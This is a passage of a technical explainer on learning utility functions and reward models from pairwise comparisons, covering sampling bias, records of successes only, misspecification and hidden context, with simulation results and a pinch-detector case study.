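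An uneven sample can still make estimates much less precise. If designs A, B and C are almost equally good, an estimate of the difference between two of them from n direct comparisons has a variance of about 4/n. With 505 comparisons of A with B and 505 of B with C, the standard error of the difference between A and C is √(4/505 + 4/505), or 0.13. With the same total split into 1,000 comparisons of A with B and 10 of B with C, it is 0.64.

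Pukdee and colleagues measure this effect using a quantity they call connectivity. It is low if two utility functions can differ a lot on the outcomes that matter but hardly differ on the recorded comparisons. For a list of separate designs, connectivity is zero if the designs can be split into two groups with no comparisons between them. For a linear utility function, it is zero if some feature, or some combination of features, has the same value for both items in every pair.

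They also computed connectivity for four public collections of comparisons between chatbot answers. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each, then tested all four models on comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the collections. Another reward model supplied the correct label for each test comparison. The margin is the typical difference in score between two answers.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Correct predictions |
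|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two collections with low connectivity concentrate on safety, while the test covers general requests. This fits the theory, but there are only four collections, and they differ in many other ways. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test.

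### Selection on something the model leaves out

The argument above fails if selection depends on a quality that the expert cares about but the analyst did not record. Suppose a design's true utility is a + h, where a is a recorded quality and h is an unrecorded one, such as a quiet motor. The two are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the department keeps every design, a design with a = 1 beats one with a = 0 in 71% of comparisons, and the fitted weight on a is 0.90.

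Now suppose the department discards designs with a total utility of 0. Every remaining design with a = 0 has a quiet motor, but only half of those with a = 1 do. A design with a = 1 now wins only 62% of the comparisons, and the fitted weight falls to 0.47. The expert answered as before, but the quiet motors partly made up for the lack of a. A record of successes is likely to have this problem whenever success depends on something that isn't in the files.

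### Questions that depend on earlier answers

An analyst who uses earlier answers to choose the next question, as Lin and colleagues do, also ends up with an unrepresentative set of pairs. This is harmless if the rule for choosing questions uses only recorded answers and the analyst keeps all of them. The probability of the whole record is a product of two factors for each question:

P(question | earlier questions and answers) × P(answer | question, p)

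The first factor is the same for every utility function because the analyst chose the question without knowing the true p. It therefore cancels in Bayes' rule, and the posterior is the same as if the analyst had fixed the questions in advance.

The bias from choosing later questions based on earlier answers does not cancel if the analyst discards those earlier answers. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the analyst repeats the comparison only if A loses the first time. In 100 such trials, A wins at once in 50, loses and then wins in 25, and loses twice in 25. A therefore wins 75 of 150 comparisons, which is the correct rate of one half. If the analyst keeps only the last answer from each trial, A wins 75 of 100, and the fitted difference in utility is 1.10 instead of 0.

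All this assumes that the family of utility functions is correct. If it is wrong, adaptive questions still affect the estimate, because they tend to concentrate on designs that looked good early in the search.

### A misspecified model and a gap in the record

When the family does not contain the true utility function, it may be impossible to match every pair. The fit then has to accept errors on some pairs to avoid errors on others. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry fit minimises

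Σ w(A, B) × KL(q ‖ m)

where w(A, B) is the share of comparisons between A and B, and KL measures how far the model's probability m is from the true probability q. Pairs that the expert compared often count most, and pairs that nobody compared count for nothing. The fit therefore moves towards the function that works best in the sampled region.

Reward models depend heavily on the chosen family of functions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts their data with that of Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had each taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward-model data, each answer typically occurs in only one comparison. This is too little to determine a separate utility for each answer, so the developer has to predict utilities from the answers' features.

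A small example shows what can happen outside the sampled region. Suppose a manufacturer divides a budget between safety and comfort, with shares f₁ and f₂ that sum to 1. The expert's true utility is

u = 2 min(0.5, f₁) + 0.5 f₂

Spending on safety is therefore very valuable until it reaches half of the budget, and has no value beyond that. Every past project spent at least half on safety, so the first term was always 1 and the utility was 1 + 0.5 f₂. A linear utility function that gives f₁ no weight and f₂ a weight of 0.5 reproduces every difference between these projects exactly. Adding a constant of 1 puts it on the same scale as the true utility:

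| Safety share f₁ | On record? | True utility | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 0.25 | No | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| 0 | No | 0.500 | 1.500 |

The optimiser chooses a plan that spends nothing on safety. The plan's learned utility is 1.5, but its true utility is 0.5, half that of the worst project on record. One of the recorded projects had already reached the true optimum of 1.25. More comparisons of past projects would not correct the error, and a test on held-out comparisons would not detect it. The next section describes an experiment that measures the harm caused by learning from records of successes.

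### When a posterior protects against the gap

A posterior over linear utility functions does not prevent this mistake, because it narrows around the same linear fit.

Suppose instead that the analyst considers two hypotheses: that safety matters up to half of the budget, which is the truth, and that safety never matters. Both fit the records equally well, so the expert's answers do not change their relative probabilities. If the true hypothesis has a probability of P, then below f₁ = 0.5 each additional unit of f₁ changes the mean utility by

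1.5P − 0.5(1 − P) = 2P − 0.5

This is positive if P is above 0.25. Above f₁ = 0.5, more spending on safety lowers utility under both hypotheses. Averaging therefore keeps f₁ at 0.5 if P is above 0.25, and otherwise sets it to 0. With P = 0.3, for example, the mean utility is 1.25 at f₁ = 0.5 and 1.2 at f₁ = 0. With P = 0.2, the mean utility at f₁ = 0 rises to 1.3, and the optimiser makes the same mistake as with the linear fit. Choosing the option with the highest minimum utility would keep f₁ at 0.5 for any P, as long as the analyst puts both functions on the same scale for the recorded projects.

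The analyst might also be unsure where the benefit of safety stops. Suppose the utility is 2 min(d, f₁) + 0.5 f₂, where d is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and every such d fits the records. The probability that raising f₁ still increases the safety benefit is 1 − 2f₁, so raising f₁ increases the mean utility as long as 2(1 − 2f₁) exceeds 0.5. The optimiser therefore chooses f₁ = 0.375. With the true d of 0.5, this choice has a utility of 1.06, which is far better than the 0.5 from the linear fit but worse than the best project on record.

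Averaging over a family of utility functions protects against a gap in the record only if the family includes functions that are roughly right in the gap and the prior gives them enough probability. How much probability is enough depends on what the optimiser could gain or lose there. A flexible family such as a Gaussian process is more uncertain far from the record, but this uncertainty affects the choice only if the optimiser is pessimistic, not if it maximises only the mean.

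No prior over utility functions is enough if the likelihood is wrong. When the department loses answers that favour B, or discards designs because of an unrecorded quality, the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood does not describe how the recorded comparisons were produced. The posterior then narrows around the wrong function, even if the family of utility functions contains the right one. To avoid this, the analyst must model the selection, which requires knowing or estimating how the comparisons were selected.

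### How the choice of pairs can reverse a ranking

A biased sample can also change the optimiser's choice even when the record includes every option and every pair. Suppose an expert compares three designs, and the true log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.2 for A over C. A wins most of its comparisons against each of the others, so it seems the best design.

No utility function fits these numbers exactly. If A is ahead of B by 0.1 and B is ahead of C by 0.5, A should be ahead of C by 0.6 rather than 0.2. Xing proves that when log-odds are small, the Bradley-Terry fit is close to a weighted least-squares fit, which minimises

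Σ w(i, j) × (log-odds of i over j − (uᵢ − uⱼ))²

where uᵢ is the fitted utility of design i. The fit has to spread the mismatch of 0.4 over the three pairs, and each pair's share is inversely proportional to its weight. With equal weights, each pair absorbs 0.133. This is more than A's lead of 0.1 over B, so B moves into first place. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and 10% are of each other pair, the A–B pair absorbs only 0.024 and A stays ahead.

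| Difference | Log-odds | Fit with equal sampling | Fit with 80% on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| B over C | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| A over C | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

With C's utility set to 0, equal sampling gives A a utility of 0.33 and B 0.37, while the uneven sample gives A 0.39 and B 0.31. If the other two pairs split the remaining comparisons equally, A ranks first whenever more than 43% of all comparisons are between A and B. The optimiser's choice therefore depends on how often each pair is compared, even with unlimited answers.

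In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in general that if the best Bradley-Terry fit gets the probability for some pair wrong, there is another sampling distribution over the same options that gives different fitted utilities. They assume that data is unlimited, that each option's fitted utility can take any value, and that both options in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

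The proof starts from the fact that the best fit matches each option's true average win rate against the sampled options. In the example with equal sampling, A truly wins 52.5% of its comparisons with B and 55.0% of those with C, an average of 53.7%. The fit gives 49.2% and 58.3%, which have the same average because the errors for the two pairs cancel. If the analyst samples B more often, these errors no longer cancel, so the fitted utilities have to change.

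The distribution of comparisons matters when developers train a language model in several rounds. After each round the model writes different answers, so new comparisons come from a different distribution. Munos and colleagues argue that developers then have to retrain the reward model. They favour a model that takes two answers and predicts which one people prefer. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, this model's predictions don't depend on how often each pair occurred.

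Pukdee and colleagues tested in a simulation how much more data helps. They took preferences that a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, then altered them so that no such model could, while keeping the best-fitting utility function the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned utilities came close to that function in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data brought the fit closer to the best approximation, but could not remove the error that arose because no Bradley-Terry model fits the altered preferences.

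Pukdee and colleagues also show theoretically that a Bradley-Terry model can always represent the resulting preferences if the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt come from two independent sources. They warn that the model may not fit if developers make the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

### Is A or B really better?

In Xing's theory, inconsistent log-odds can arise because some differences are easier to notice than others. The log-odds of a comparison are

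default + attention × true difference in utility

where the default covers influences such as the order of the answers, and attention is how strongly the expert responds to the difference. Suppose A, B and C have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with no default. The log-odds in the example arise if attention is 0.5 for B against C and 0.1 for the other pairs. Perhaps C has an obvious fault, while A's advantage over B only shows in the test report. A is then the best design, and equal sampling leads to the wrong choice.

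The answers alone can't confirm this explanation. Xing shows that with suitable attention and defaults for each pair, any set of utilities can produce the same answers. If the analyst rules out defaults, the majority's choice in each pair shows which option is better, but the effect of attention still can't be separated from the size of the difference in utility. A Bayesian prior over utilities, a larger model or more answers of the same kind can't resolve this without further assumptions or another kind of evidence.

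Xing also derives a lower limit on the error of any method, including one that chooses its questions adaptively, so the problem is not limited to passively collected records. When attention is low, the information in each answer is proportional to the square of attention, so halving attention means the analyst needs about four times as many answers. Giving experts the time or tools to see a difference they barely notice may help more than asking about it more often.

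In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, people differed in how strongly they responded to the same difference. The 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and the slope linking the true difference to the log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. The task had a right answer, so it is only an indirect guide to preferences. But if experts differ this much and judge different pairs, their combined answers can be inconsistent, as in the example.

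### Experts with different preferences

A group's answers can be inconsistent even if each member is perfectly consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, who rank options 1, 2 and 3 as follows:

- The first person prefers 3 to 1 and 1 to 2.
- The second prefers 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.
- The third prefers 1 to 2 and 2 to 3.

Two of the three people prefer option 1 to option 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. No utility function can represent these majorities. In a related example with three types of people in almost equal numbers, the option with the highest fitted utility changes when the share of one type rises from just below a third to just above. A slight imbalance in who answers can therefore change which option ranks highest.

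*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines the result of fitting a single utility function to such a group's comparisons. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as who answered. It proves that if the analyst samples every pair equally often, the fitted utility ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins. In the three-design example, B comes first under equal sampling because its large lead over C gives it the highest average.

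The Borda count can conflict with the group's average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, whose developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But if people answer without error, 80% of the answers are against it, and the fitted utility of mentioning it is log(20/80), or −1.39.

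A representative sample does not necessarily solve this problem. If low-income students make up 40% of the actual users, a representative sample changes the fitted utility to log(40/60), or −0.41, which is still negative even though the true average gain is 3.4. The sample now matches the users, but the answers don't measure how much each group gains or loses.

For the same reason, no method can always recover the average utility from error-free comparisons if the data don't identify the group. If the low-income students gained only 2 units instead of 10, the answers in the original example would be identical, but the average gain would be −0.4, so the correct decision would be the opposite one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general, even for unlimited comparisons. They also show that, with equal sampling, the ranking is right if each option's utility varies around its average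 in the same way, independently of the other options, and the variation meets a mild condition that normal distributions satisfy. The grant doesn't meet these conditions, because its value varies much more between students than the value of most other advice.

The instructions given to annotators may also be hidden context. In HH-RLHF, half of the comparisons reflect which answer is more helpful, and the other half reflect which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness data and 25% for the model trained on both.

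They also trained models that learn a range of utilities for each answer. Judging answers by the lowest 1% of this range reduced the rate for the combined data to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The range measures disagreement in the data, so unlike a posterior, it need not narrow as comparisons accumulate. An analyst who fits a posterior over a single utility function can therefore be almost certain of the result even if the experts disagree strongly.

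### How large the loss can become

Individual experts also make errors, which carry some information about how strongly each one feels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much of the problem remains. Each expert in their model has utilities between 0 and 1 and answers according to a Bradley-Terry model based on their own utilities, in which a parameter β multiplies the difference in utility. They measure the loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the option the method chooses.

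Suppose β = 5 and one expert in five gives option A a utility of 1 and every other option 0, while the other four give A a utility of 0 and every other option 0.1. A then wins about 50% of its comparisons, because the first expert's strong preference raises their probability of choosing A only to 99%. The comparisons make all the options look equally good, although A's average utility is 0.20 and that of each other option is 0.08.

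Gölz and colleagues prove that if each expert answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 at β = 5, or below about β/2 for large β. The Bradley-Terry fit has a distortion of at most 6.4 at β = 5 if the optimiser can choose any of the options on record.

The result can be much worse if the optimiser can't choose the option that dominates the record. Suppose C is an excellent pinch detector that the supplier no longer makes, and the choice is now between A and B. With β = 5, the experts have these utilities:

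| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of experts | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of experts | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A has an average utility of 0.194 and B of 0.03, and A would win 71% of direct comparisons with B. But if the department compared nearly every design with C, the ranking of A and B depends mainly on how often each beat C. B beat C 3.6% of the time, because a few experts love it, and A did so 3.2% of the time. If the record contains a thousand comparisons of each with C for every direct comparison between A and B, the fit ranks B above A. The optimiser then chooses detector B, even though its average utility is less than a sixth of A's.

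This example follows a proof by Gölz and colleagues in which the distortion grows exponentially with β. There, C is an answer that a language model hardly ever gives, and a limit on how far training may change the model keeps that answer rare. If the analyst may also choose which options to pair, rather than drawing both independently from one distribution, the distortion can have no upper limit for a given β.

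Gölz and colleagues find this worrying for Chatbot Arena, which compares new and highly ranked language models more often than others. But their bounds describe the worst possible groups of users, so they do not show that the actual ranking is wrong. They also leave open how large the distortion can become in training if the recorded answers come from the same distribution as the model's usual answers.

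The method of Munos and colleagues avoids the exponential loss by looking for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy the developer allows. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion stays at about β/2 for large β, however the analyst samples the pairs. The policy may have to choose at random among several options, which is acceptable for a chatbot but of little use to an engineer who must put a single pinch detector into production.

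## A test with random records and with records of successes only

Khan and colleagues tested the two problems together in simulations. They learned utility functions from small records of past designs and compared point estimates with the full posterior. Some records held randomly chosen designs, and others held only successes. They then used an optimiser to choose new designs with the learned functions and checked how good those designs really were.

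The figures here come from the study's earlier version, *Efficient Utility Function Learning for Multi-Objective Parameter Optimization with Prior Knowledge*. The 2025 revision, *Efficient Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Historical Examples*, includes a comparison with BOPE, the interactive method of Lin and colleagues, so its results may differ.

### What the engineer states in advance

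The utility function is a weighted sum of curves, one for each measured outcome. Each curve takes values between 0 and 1 and never changes direction. Before the expert compares anything, the engineer can state whether more of an outcome is better or worse, and the limits beyond which a change no longer matters.

For the pinch detector, an engineer might state that less force is always better, that all forces above 150 newtons are equally unacceptable, and that reducing force below 60 newtons has no further value. The comparisons then only have to determine the curve between these limits and how much force matters relative to false reversals.

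The researchers used three versions of this family:

- In the informed family, they set the direction and the limits of each curve in advance.
- In the adaptable family, the comparisons have to reveal the direction, and the limits are simply the ends of the outcome's range. Two adjustable parameters still allow a curve to level off early, so this family can produce the same utility functions as the informed one.
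- In the linear family, each curve is a straight line over the whole range, and only the weights are unknown.

They also tested two more flexible methods that assume neither a direction nor a weighted sum: a Gaussian process and a support vector machine, which returns a single best-fitting function.

The researchers sampled the posterior with four Markov chains, stopping when R-hat fell below 1.1 or after a million samples. The R-hat threshold is looser than the common 1.01, and a run that stopped at a million samples may not have converged. The researchers then compared the best-fit score, the mean-parameter score and the mean utility, which uses the full posterior. They refined the best fit with a few more optimisation steps and computed the mean utility from 20,000 randomly chosen posterior samples.

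### Four problems with invented experts

No human expert took part in the simulations. For each of four design problems, the researchers wrote a formula for the expert's utility and used it to answer every comparison. ZDT3 and DTLZ2 are standard mathematical test problems, while CAR and WATER come from car design and water management. The formulas use outcomes scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Problem | Outcomes | Expert's utility |
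|---|---|---|
| ZDT3 | 2 | 2 min(0.5, f₁) × 2 min(0.5, f₂) |
| DTLZ2 | 3 | 0.3 f₁f₂ + 0.7 (2 min(0.5, f₃))² |
| CAR | 3 | 0.3 f₁f₂ + 0.7 (2 min(0.5, f₃))² |
| WATER | 5 | 0.2 f₁f₂ + 0.4 f₃f₄ + 0.4 (2 min(0.5, f₅))² |

The term min(0.5, f) means that the expert is indifferent to improvements beyond the middle of the range. The informed and adaptable families can reproduce this but not the products or the squares, so both families are misspecified. On ZDT3, for example, the outcome (0.2, 0.2) has a utility of 0.16, while (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) both have a utility of 0. Suppose the analyst models utility as a weighted sum of two curves, with weights that sum to one, and each curve rises linearly from 0 to 1 as its objective goes from 0 to 0.5. Then (0.2, 0.2) scores 0.4 whatever the weights, and at least one of the other two outcomes scores 0.5 or more.

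Studies in this field often use simulated experts. According to *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Algorithms*, it is hard to repeat an experiment with enough people, and enough times, to trust the results. The paper also says that simulations need realistic decision-makers, and that earlier simulations used simple utility functions. The four formulas above are harder to learn than a plain weighted sum, but nobody has shown that they resemble an engineer's preferences.

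The simulated answers also contain no errors, so the uncertainty in these tests comes from having few records. The results do not show whether averaging would help more or less with an inconsistent expert.

Each record held 10, 20 or 50 designs, and the simulated expert compared every pair once, which gave 45, 190 or 1,225 answers. The researchers then ranked 10,000 random designs by the learned utility and by the true one. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means 75% of the pairs are in the right order.

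### What the posterior added with random records

With 10 random records, averaging over the posterior gave the best ranking for the informed family on all four problems:

| Problem | Informed: best fit | Informed: mean parameters | Informed: full posterior | Linear: best fit | Linear: mean parameters | Linear: full posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDT3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
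| DTLZ2 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CAR | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| WATER | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On ZDT3, the share of correctly ordered pairs rises from about 76% with the best fit to 94% with the full posterior. The gain shrinks as records accumulate and the posterior narrows. Averaged over the four problems, the full posterior is ahead of the best fit by 0.29 with 10 records, 0.14 with 20 and 0.03 with 50.

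Averaging also changes which family is better. With the best fit and 10 records, the informed family ranks designs worse than the linear one on DTLZ2 and WATER, probably because it has more parameters to overfit. With the full posterior, the informed family ranks them better on every problem, although the difference on WATER is only 0.02.

The mean parameters do better than the best fit on three of the four problems, but much worse than the full posterior on ZDT3 and DTLZ2. Khan and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between the parameters. A curve that levels off later may fit the answers only if its weight also changes, so averaging each parameter separately can produce a combination that doesn't fit.

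In the linear family, the mean parameters and the full posterior never differ by more than 0.01. The researchers say the full posterior gains nothing here because the parameters do not depend on one another, but the earlier proof for linear utilities holds even if the weights are strongly correlated.

The adaptable family usually benefits from the full posterior too. On ZDT3 with 20 records, it scores 0.64 with the best fit, 0.56 with the mean parameters and 0.85 with the full posterior. But on CAR with 50 records, it scores 0.79 with the best fit and only 0.68 with the full posterior.

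Each figure is an average of five trials, and the tables give no intervals. If single trials varied with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.1. The gain of 0.36 on ZDT3 would then be clear, while the gain of 0.07 over the mean parameters on WATER could be due to chance. The direction is consistent, however, since with random records the informed family's full posterior scores highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of problem and record size and ties for highest in the other.

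The flexible methods did better than the informed family on WATER, the problem with two products in its formula. The support vector machine scored 0.66 with 10 records and 0.89 with 50, compared with 0.56 and 0.77 for the informed posterior. On CAR, the informed posterior did better, scoring 0.64 to 0.45 with 10 records. According to the abstract of the 2025 revision, the method outperforms standard Gaussian processes and BOPE across four domains. The earlier rankings do not support the claim about Gaussian processes on WATER, where the Gaussian process scored 0.64 with 10 random records.

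### Records that contain only successes

To imitate a department that keeps only its final designs, the researchers generated 1,000 random designs for each place in the record and stored the one with the highest true utility. A record of 10 designs thus contains the winners from 10,000. The simulated expert again compared every pair without error. The table shows the tau of the informed family with the full posterior, first for random records and then for successes only:

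| Problem | 10 records | 20 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDT3 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.93 → 0.87 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| DTLZ2 | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.79 |
| CAR | 0.64 → 0.06 | 0.77 → 0.02 | 0.80 → 0.14 |
| WATER | 0.56 → 0.42 | 0.65 → 0.32 | 0.77 → 0.43 |

The worst case is CAR, where the share of pairs in the right order falls from about 82% to 53% with 10 records, hardly better than guessing. The other methods also ranked designs poorly on CAR. With 10 successes, the adaptable and linear families scored −0.05 and −0.01, the support vector machine 0.06 and the Gaussian process 0.14.

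The expert's formula may explain this. The highest utility found for CAR is 0.816, and the first term can contribute at most 0.3, so a design near that maximum must have an f₃ of at least 0.43. The expert is indifferent to increases in f₃ above 0.5. If the recorded successes are close to the maximum, comparing them shows little about how utility depends on f₃, which can contribute up to 0.7.

This explanation is incomplete, because the formula for DTLZ2 is the same, yet with 10 records the informed family ranked designs there slightly better after learning from successes than after learning from random designs. With only five trials, that difference of 0.07 may be chance. The harm probably also depends on how the outcomes vary together. If nearly all designs that are good on one outcome are bad on another, a small error in the weights can reverse much of the ranking.

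DTLZ2 does show how much the stated directions can help. With 10 successes, the Gaussian process's score fell from 0.81 to −0.18, so it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. The support vector machine's score fell from 0.85 to 0.46, while the informed posterior scored 0.87.

On ZDT3, the informed posterior scored about 0.88 regardless of how many successes it learned from. A design reaches the maximum utility of 1 once both outcomes reach the middle of their range, and a set of 1,000 random designs probably includes some that do. Most of the stored designs may then be equally good, in which case comparing them would add almost no information and the good ranking would come mainly from what the researchers stated in advance.

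The best fit for the same family and problem fell from 0.88 with 10 successes to 0.74 with 20 and 0.55 with 50. The advantage of the full posterior therefore grew from zero to 0.33 with more records of successes, whereas it shrank with more random records.

More successes made the ranking worse in several other tests:

- On DTLZ2, the adaptable family with the full posterior fell from 0.77 with 10 records to 0.70 with 50.
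- On WATER, the best fit for the adaptable family fell from 0.26 to −0.05.
- On CAR, the linear family with the full posterior fell from −0.01 to −0.05.

Khan and colleagues explain that, with more records, the learned function fits the sampled region more closely, which can make it worse elsewhere. They therefore advise engineers to log every trial.

Averaging did not always help with biased records. On CAR with 50 successes, the informed family scored 0.24 with the best fit and 0.14 with the full posterior. But in most of the tests, the full posterior was the best of the three settings.

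### From the ranking to the chosen design

A ranking covers all designs, but an optimiser only has to find the best one. Suppose a learned utility function ranks the best of ten designs first and the other nine in reverse order. It orders 9 of the 45 pairs correctly, so tau is −0.6, but the optimiser still chooses the best design. If the function instead ranks the worst design first and the other nine in the correct order, tau is 0.6, but the optimiser chooses the worst design.

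The researchers therefore ran a Bayesian optimiser for 800 steps on utility functions learned from 10 records. They fixed one setting at a value that had not occurred before, to imitate a new product variant. The table gives the true utility of the design that scored highest under the learned function, averaged over five repetitions. The last column is the highest utility among ten million random designs, an approximate upper bound.

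| Problem | Records | Informed | Adaptable | Linear | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDT3 | Random | 1.000 | 0.426 | 0.355 | 1.000 |
| ZDT3 | Successes | 1.000 | 0.353 | 0.347 | 1.000 |
| DTLZ2 | Random | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| DTLZ2 | Successes | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| CAR | Random | 0.806 | 0.585 | 0.497 | 0.816 |
| CAR | Successes | 0.803 | 0.388 | 0.310 | 0.816 |
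| WATER | Random | 0.201 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.413 |
| WATER | Successes | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.413 |

On CAR, the informed family chose almost equally good designs from random records and from records of successes only, even though the successes-only records made its ranking very poor. The researchers suggest that the facts stated in advance lead the optimiser to the region of good designs, where a record of successes describes the expert's preferences well enough.

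The adaptable family lost a third of its utility on CAR, and the linear family lost 38%. All three families used the full posterior, so using it was not enough to protect against the biased record. The informed family differed from the adaptable one mainly in the facts stated in advance.

In at least three of the five repetitions with the adaptable family, the optimiser chose a design with f₃ below 0.5. A CAR design has a utility of at least 0.7 once f₃ reaches 0.5, so three such designs would have raised the average to at least 0.42, but it was only 0.388. This failure resembles that of the manufacturer in the previous section, who stops spending on safety because every past project had enough of it.

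If f₃ hardly affects the comparisons on record, we cannot tell from the answers whether more of it is good or bad. When the optimiser averages over both possibilities, it gains little by keeping f₃ high. Once the engineer has stated that more is better up to 0.5, every function in the posterior with a positive weight on f₃ increases with f₃ up to that point, so the average does too.

This protection depends on the stated facts being right. In the simulations they were exact, because the researchers took them from the expert's formula. On ZDT3, they set the upper limit for the second outcome at 4, the value beyond which the invented expert no longer cares about improvement. If an engineer set it at 2, the optimiser would gain nothing by going further, and a design that stopped there would have at most half the utility of the best one. The researchers did not test how wrong a stated limit could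 be before it did more harm than good.

Two of the four problems provide little evidence about how biased records affect the final design. On DTLZ2, every method came within 0.003 of the upper bound, because f₃ alone provides a utility of 0.7. On WATER, every method reached only about half of the bound. Designs learned from successes were slightly better than those learned from random records, although the informed ranking had fallen from 0.56 to 0.42. The researchers think this problem needs more records. Another cause may be the two products in the expert's formula, which a weighted sum could not reproduce even with more records.

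The experiment also doesn't show whether averaging over the posterior leads to better designs. The researchers report final designs only for the full posterior, so these can't be compared with designs from a best fit or from mean parameters. They show that averaging improves the ranking, but CAR shows that a ranking can change greatly while the chosen design stays almost the same.

### The pinch detector

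The researchers also used the method to develop a real pinch detector. They had 30 past designs and eight expert rules, each of which ranked the designs differently. Taking every pair from every ranking gives 3,480 comparisons, but far fewer independent judgements.

For this task, the researchers added an F_β score to the utility function. In its usual form, this score combines the share of real events that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real, and β sets how much the first share counts relative to the second. The sampler estimated β together with the other parameters.

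They then used the optimiser to choose settings for seven variants of the product and compared these with settings chosen by experts. On six of the seven variants, the optimiser's settings were at least as good on all four quality measures. Three experts also examined the results and considered them competitive with manual tuning.

This result is better evidence than the simulations that the method is useful in practice, because the preferences and the product are real. But the researchers did not repeat the task with a point estimate, the linear family or a record that included failures, so we cannot tell how much of the success came from the posterior and how much from the engineers' knowledge of the product.

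## Detecting a biased sample

Khan and colleagues knew which of their records were biased because they had created the bias themselves, but an analyst who receives a department's files has to check for bias. Accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't enough to detect it, because the held-out pairs come from the same files. Of the other checks, those that need no new answers from the expert take the least work, so it makes sense to run them first.

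### How the records arose

The analyst can begin by asking how a trial gets into the files. Answering this requires the test rig's log and someone who remembers the work. If the rig ran 900 trials and the files hold 30 designs, 97% of the trials are missing, and the analyst should ask who chose the 30 and why. The analyst should also ask who picked the pairs, what happened to skipped questions and ties, and whose preferences the answers represent.

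The sample is more likely to be biased if engineers kept designs because they succeeded, or if the choice depended on something that isn't in the files, such as the sound of the motor. The log may also be incomplete, because an engineer who stops a run after ten seconds when it is obviously going wrong may never count it as a trial.

### Distance and overlap

The next check compares the recorded outcomes with those the optimiser will evaluate. The analyst can sample the latter by running the optimiser on several draws from the posterior and saving the outcomes it evaluates.

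The simplest measure is the distance from each proposed outcome to the nearest record. Suppose the recorded forces have a standard deviation of 10 newtons and the false reversals have one of 1 per thousand closings. Dividing each quantity by its standard deviation puts both on one scale, on which 95% of the recorded designs have another record within 0.6 units. The optimiser proposes a detector with 40 newtons and 6 false reversals, and the nearest record has 60 newtons and 4. The distance is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. This is well above 0.6, so the learned utility of this proposal is an extrapolation.

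With nine outcomes and thirty records, almost every new design is far from the records. Distance also gives an outcome the expert ignores as much weight as one the expert cares about. When there are many outcomes, a classifier is often more useful than distance. The analyst labels each example as "record" or "candidate", trains the classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on examples it has not seen. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random candidate as more candidate-like than a random record. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them completely. With 30 examples in each set, chance alone can produce an AUC of about 0.65.

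A high AUC means that the sets differ, though the difference may not matter to the expert. If the AUC is low, the sets are similar in the measured outcomes but may differ in others. Neither the distance nor the classifier uses information about which designs the expert compared with each other.

### The graph of compared items

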